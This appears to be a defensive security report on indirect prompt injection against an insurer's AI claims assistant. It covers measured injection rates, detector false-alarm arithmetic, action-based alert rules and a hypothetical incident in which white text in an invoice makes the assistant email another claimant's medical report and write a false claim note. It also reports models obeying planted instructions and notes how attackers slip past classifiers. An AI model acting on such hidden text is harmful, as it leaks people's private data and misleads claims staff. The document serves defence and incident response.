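In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for almost 4,000 suspicious phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million addresses. Many came from site owners who wanted to confuse or keep out the programs that collect text for AI companies. Of the 15,387 injections found, including those from two other search services, only 13 were attempts to steal data.

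GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is more like the claims assistant, because strangers can post text there that a project's own AI agents read. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display to people. They found 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI, but two-thirds of these came from projects coordinating their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, or one in 3.3 million of the items examined. Nine of the attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had probably studied the project first.

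Job applications may be the closest comparison, since applicants, like repairers, upload documents to get something from the company that reads them. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 196,682 résumés and flagged 2,030, about 1%. More than 90% of these contained hidden skills or experience but no instruction, which for the insurer would be equivalent to an invoice with a false amount. The study's percentages imply that roughly 140 of all the résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction.

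The GitHub and résumé rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, so neither gives the insurer a reliable estimate for its own invoices. The calculations below assume a rate between the two, one attack in 10,000 requests, which is two attacks a day.

The trends also conflict. Google reported in April 2026 that malicious injections in a public web archive rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most were unsophisticated. Nakibly and Babo saw no clear trend in attacks on GitHub. In one of the two collections of résumés, the share of résumés with hidden text fell from about 1.2% in 2024 to 0.67% in late 2025.

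### Attempts and successful attacks

Most of these attempts would probably fail. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, and gave them each page in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden, and the insurer's software does much the same when it extracts text from a PDF.

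Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models with simulated tools. One small OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, at least partly obeyed eight, and the other four models obeyed none. They ran each attack only once per model, and a model that obeys 7% of the time would have about a 4% chance of resisting all 43. The strongest Claude model in the test returned no answer in 22 cases. This stopped the attack but also the legitimate task, so a sudden increase in empty answers might be a sign of planted text.

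Neither study counted real victims. The harm from a successful injection depends on what the agent can do, as the security company Forcepoint points out in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Forcepoint found a web page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. Mascellino reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) that Zscaler, another security company, found sites that tried to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. The claims assistant can't make payments, so such text would do nothing, but an instruction to email a medical report might cause harm.

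### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. If two of 20,000 daily requests are attacks, it would catch 1.8 attacks a day on average and wrongly flag about 200 legitimate requests.

`share of alerts that are real = 1.8 / (1.8 + 200) = 0.9%`

Staff would read about 112 alerts for each real attack. At three minutes per alert, reviewing the alerts would take ten hours a day, and staff would probably start dismissing them unread.

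A detector that caught every attack would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 1%, because nearly all alerts come from harmless requests. Reducing the false positive rate helps much more, but it would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for half the alerts to be real. To show that a detector meets that rate, the insurer would need to test it on more than 30,000 harmless requests with no false alarms.

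Zhang and colleagues tested three existing detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden injections. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100, but only 0.9% of its alerts were correct, so it must have flagged more than 9,000 résumés. PromptGuard raised about 11 alerts and caught only five of the 100. It detects instructions, and most of the injections contained only keywords.

Nakibly and Babo had a similar problem even with a strong model as the judge. The model labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but only 32 of these were among the 43 attacks they finally confirmed. It had put the other 11 confirmed attacks in a less serious category.

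Standard wording caused many of their false alarms. Of the 13,141 items that the model kept, 60% contained only text that GitHub had copied from a project's own template. A large repair firm's invoice template could cause the same alert hundreds of times, so the insurer should keep a list of hidden passages that staff have already checked. The software should ignore only exact matches to this list. Nakibly and Babo also counted a passage as template text if the template made up at least half of it. That rule is reasonable for research, but an attacker could exploit it by adding an instruction to a familiar template.

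### What a second signal adds

The insurer could reserve urgent alerts for requests that two detectors flag. The table assumes that each detector catches 90% of attacks, that the two miss attacks independently, and that each has a 1% false positive rate unless stated otherwise.

| Setup | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
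| One detector with a 0.1% false positive rate | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| Two detectors whose false alarms are unrelated | 1.62 | 2 | 45% |
| Two detectors, where half the first one's false alarms also set off the second | 1.62 | 100 | 1.6% |

The last row could describe two classifiers that both read the wording of an invoice. If an honest plumber writes "disregard our previous invoice and pay this one urgently", both may flag it for the same reason, in which case the second classifier adds little. An attacker who rewrites a message to get past one text classifier may also get past the other.

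A better second signal would use a different kind of evidence. A classifier could check the wording while other software checks whether the text is visible on the page, or whether the assistant then tried to email a new address. An urgently worded invoice might trigger the classifier, but it is no more likely than other invoices to contain hidden white text.

Zhang and colleagues compared two such detectors on 62,029 résumés. The first looked for tiny, faint or background-coloured text and asked a model whether it was malicious. The second compared an image of each page with the text that software could extract from it. In a random sample of 100 résumés that both detectors flagged, all contained real injections. The figure was 60% for résumés that only the first detector flagged and 48% for those that only the second flagged.

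Both detectors used GPT-5, so text that misleads GPT-5 might get past both. Requiring both detectors to agree would also have missed an estimated 29% of the injections that at least one found. The insurer could therefore treat flags from both detectors as urgent and queue flags from only one for later review.

Cost may also affect the choice. For 20,000 documents a day, the first detector would cost about $2 and the second $268. If the second checked only the documents the first had flagged (1.3% of the résumés), it would cost about $3.50 but would miss anything the first had missed.

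### Rules based on actions

Actions are often better evidence than wording, because few harmless requests lead the assistant to do something unusual. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes a test in which a small model never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs with harmless pages, but did so in almost 90% of runs with planted instructions across the main configurations. A harmless page gives a model no reason to contact that particular server, so a rule against every unfamiliar address would cause more false alarms than this test suggests. Zero in 120 runs is also compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%, which would mean 500 false alarms a day for the insurer.

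The table lists at least one suggested rule for each boundary that the insurer can observe. The last column uses names from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. These names can change between releases, so the insurer should record which release it used.

| Boundary | Raise an alert when | Harmless cause to check | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document enters the context | The reader model's answer doesn't fit its fields, or it gives no answer | A blurred scan | LLM Prompt Injection |
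| Model requests a tool | This type of request doesn't need the tool | The claimant asked two questions at once | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Email leaves | The recipient is new, or the email code refused the address | The claimant changed address | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Assistant saves a note | The same session read an outside document | An ordinary note about a missing receipt | AI Agent Context Poisoning |
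| Gateway calls the provider | Someone uses the key from a new network | The cloud company moved the gateway | Valid Accounts |
| Gateway calls the provider | A step uses ten times its usual number of tokens | A forty-page survey | Cost Harvesting |
| Letters become a tuned model | A job has no approval, or its file has the wrong hash | The data team ran a test | Poison Training Data |
| Provider returns answers and a bill | The weekly comparison changes, or the bill exceeds the gateway's count | A model update | No close match |

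The insurer can't write a useful rule for the boundary between customers who share the provider's chips, because the provider holds those records.

Software can easily apply the rule for unrelated tool calls to the redesigned assistant by comparing each action with the fixed plan. If the model chooses its own actions, developers can list the tools that each type of request needs. A second model could check unusual cases, but it should receive only the claimant's question and the proposed call, because the text planted in the invoice might cause it to classify the call as normal.

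Token limits should apply to each step, because an attack could add too few tokens to show in a daily average. In the burst-pipe trace, the reader produced 60 output tokens. An invoice that made it reason for 46 times as long would raise the count to 2,760, well above a threshold of 600.

### An incident in seven records

Suppose the attack happens before the insurer redesigns the assistant. The model still chooses its tool calls, its shared account can open every claim, and it can add notes to claim records. Claimant C-7204 uploads a roofer's invoice with white text at the bottom. The text leads the assistant to send another claimant's medical report to an outside address and add a note that the roofer's work needs no inspection.

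| Time | Event | Record that proves it | What staff lose if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | C-7204 uploads the invoice | Upload log, file hash and original PDF | Proof that a person couldn't see the text |
| 10:02:14 | The application adds the invoice's text to the context | Trace with a reference to the extracted text | Proof that the model received the instruction before it acted |
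| 10:02:19 | The model asks for claim 51877, which belongs to someone else | Tool call in the gateway log | Whether the model or faulty code chose the number |
| 10:02:20 | The claims system returns the claim and medical report | The claims system's access log | Which claim and documents the assistant opened |
| 10:02:26 | The model asks to email the report | Tool call and the email code's decision | Whether the model or the code supplied the address |
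| 10:02:27 | The mail server sends the message | Mail log with the recipient and attachment hash | Whether the report left the company |
| 10:02:33 | The model adds the false note | Claim history with the trace number | How the note got there, since it looks like a handler's |

C-7204 sees an ordinary reply. The rule for new recipients raises an alert at 10:02:27, but nobody opens it until 10:40.

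The records don't show who hid the text. C-7204 may have received the invoice by email and uploaded it without noticing the hidden text, so investigators should ask for the original message before accusing anyone. The mail log shows that another server accepted the report, but not whether anyone read it.

The times could also be misleading. If the mail server's clock is a minute slow, the email appears to have been sent before the model read the invoice. The trace avoids this problem because it links each step to the one that started it.

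The order of events also doesn't prove that the hidden text caused the email. Nakibly and Babo ran each item again without its hidden text, and counted an action as obedience only if the same model didn't take it in the second run. The insurer can use the same comparison when it replays the attack.

### The response, in order

1. **Stop the action.** Staff should switch off the email and note tools and hold any unsent messages. The assistant can still answer general questions. Recalling the email is unlikely to work once an outside server has accepted it.

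2. **Revoke credentials.** The shared account's token comes first, because it opens every claim. The attacker may never have seen the token, but replacing it costs little. Staff should also replace the provider key if there is any sign that someone reached the gateway.

3. **Preserve evidence.** Staff should pause automatic deletion, then copy the PDF, the full context, the trace, the mail log, the system prompt and the model's settings and exact version. Nobody should paste the invoice into another AI assistant for a summary, because it might follow the instruction too. If investigators use a model to sort the evidence, it should have no tools.

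4. **Remove the planted text from stores and memory.** This means the document store, any search index, the assistant's saved notes and the claim record. Searching for the words of the instruction would miss the false note about the roofer, so staff should instead search for everything that the session wrote. Closing the claim isn't enough. On GitHub, 34 of the 43 attacks were still readable in November 2026, including some in issues that maintainers had closed. The evidence copy should stay where no assistant can retrieve it.

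5. **Find other affected sessions.** About 530 other requests arrived between the alert and 10:40. A search for the file's hash finds exact copies, but one attacker on GitHub posted the same request twice and disguised the characters the second time. Staff should therefore also look for similar wording, the outside email address and other invoices from the roofer. Similar wording may be productive, because 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. Staff should then list every session that read the false note, check what those sessions wrote, and repeat until they find nothing new.

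6. **Contact the provider.** The insurer should send the request numbers, times and model version, and ask the provider to keep any related logs before they expire. It should also ask whether other customers have reported the same text.

7. **Replay the attack as a test.** This should take place in a copy of the system that contains invented people and can't send real email.

The insurer's lawyers should start work as soon as staff confirm that the report has left the insurer's systems. Under UK data protection law, an organisation must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a reportable breach, and it may also have to tell the person concerned.

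### Why a replay may give a different result

A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software usually picks one partly at random. If one early token differs, everything after it may differ too. In one run the model might begin by opening the other claim, and in the next by answering the claimant.

Setting the randomness to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of a calculation can change the last digits. In a common number format, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. The provider's chips may add numbers in a different order when the mix of customers' requests changes. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks higher.

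The provider may also have changed the model, its serving software or its filters since the attack. The insurer's system may have changed too, for example because staff have removed the false note or because the system prompt includes the current date.

One failed replay is weak evidence that the problem is gone, because an attack that works 19% of the time has an 81% chance of failing in a single run. The insurer would need about 15 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. The success rate for a particular attack is usually unknown, so 50 runs with the hidden text and 50 without it would be more informative. If the model tries to email the report in nine of the runs with the hidden text and none of the runs without it, the text is very likely the cause.

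The insurer should also repeat its direct test of the claims system and the email code, this time with the recorded tool calls and the invented people's details. Unlike the replay, this test should give the same result every time. Once the insurer has redesigned the assistant, the claims system and the email code should both reject the calls.

Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Both tests should therefore be part of release testing for every later model or prompt.
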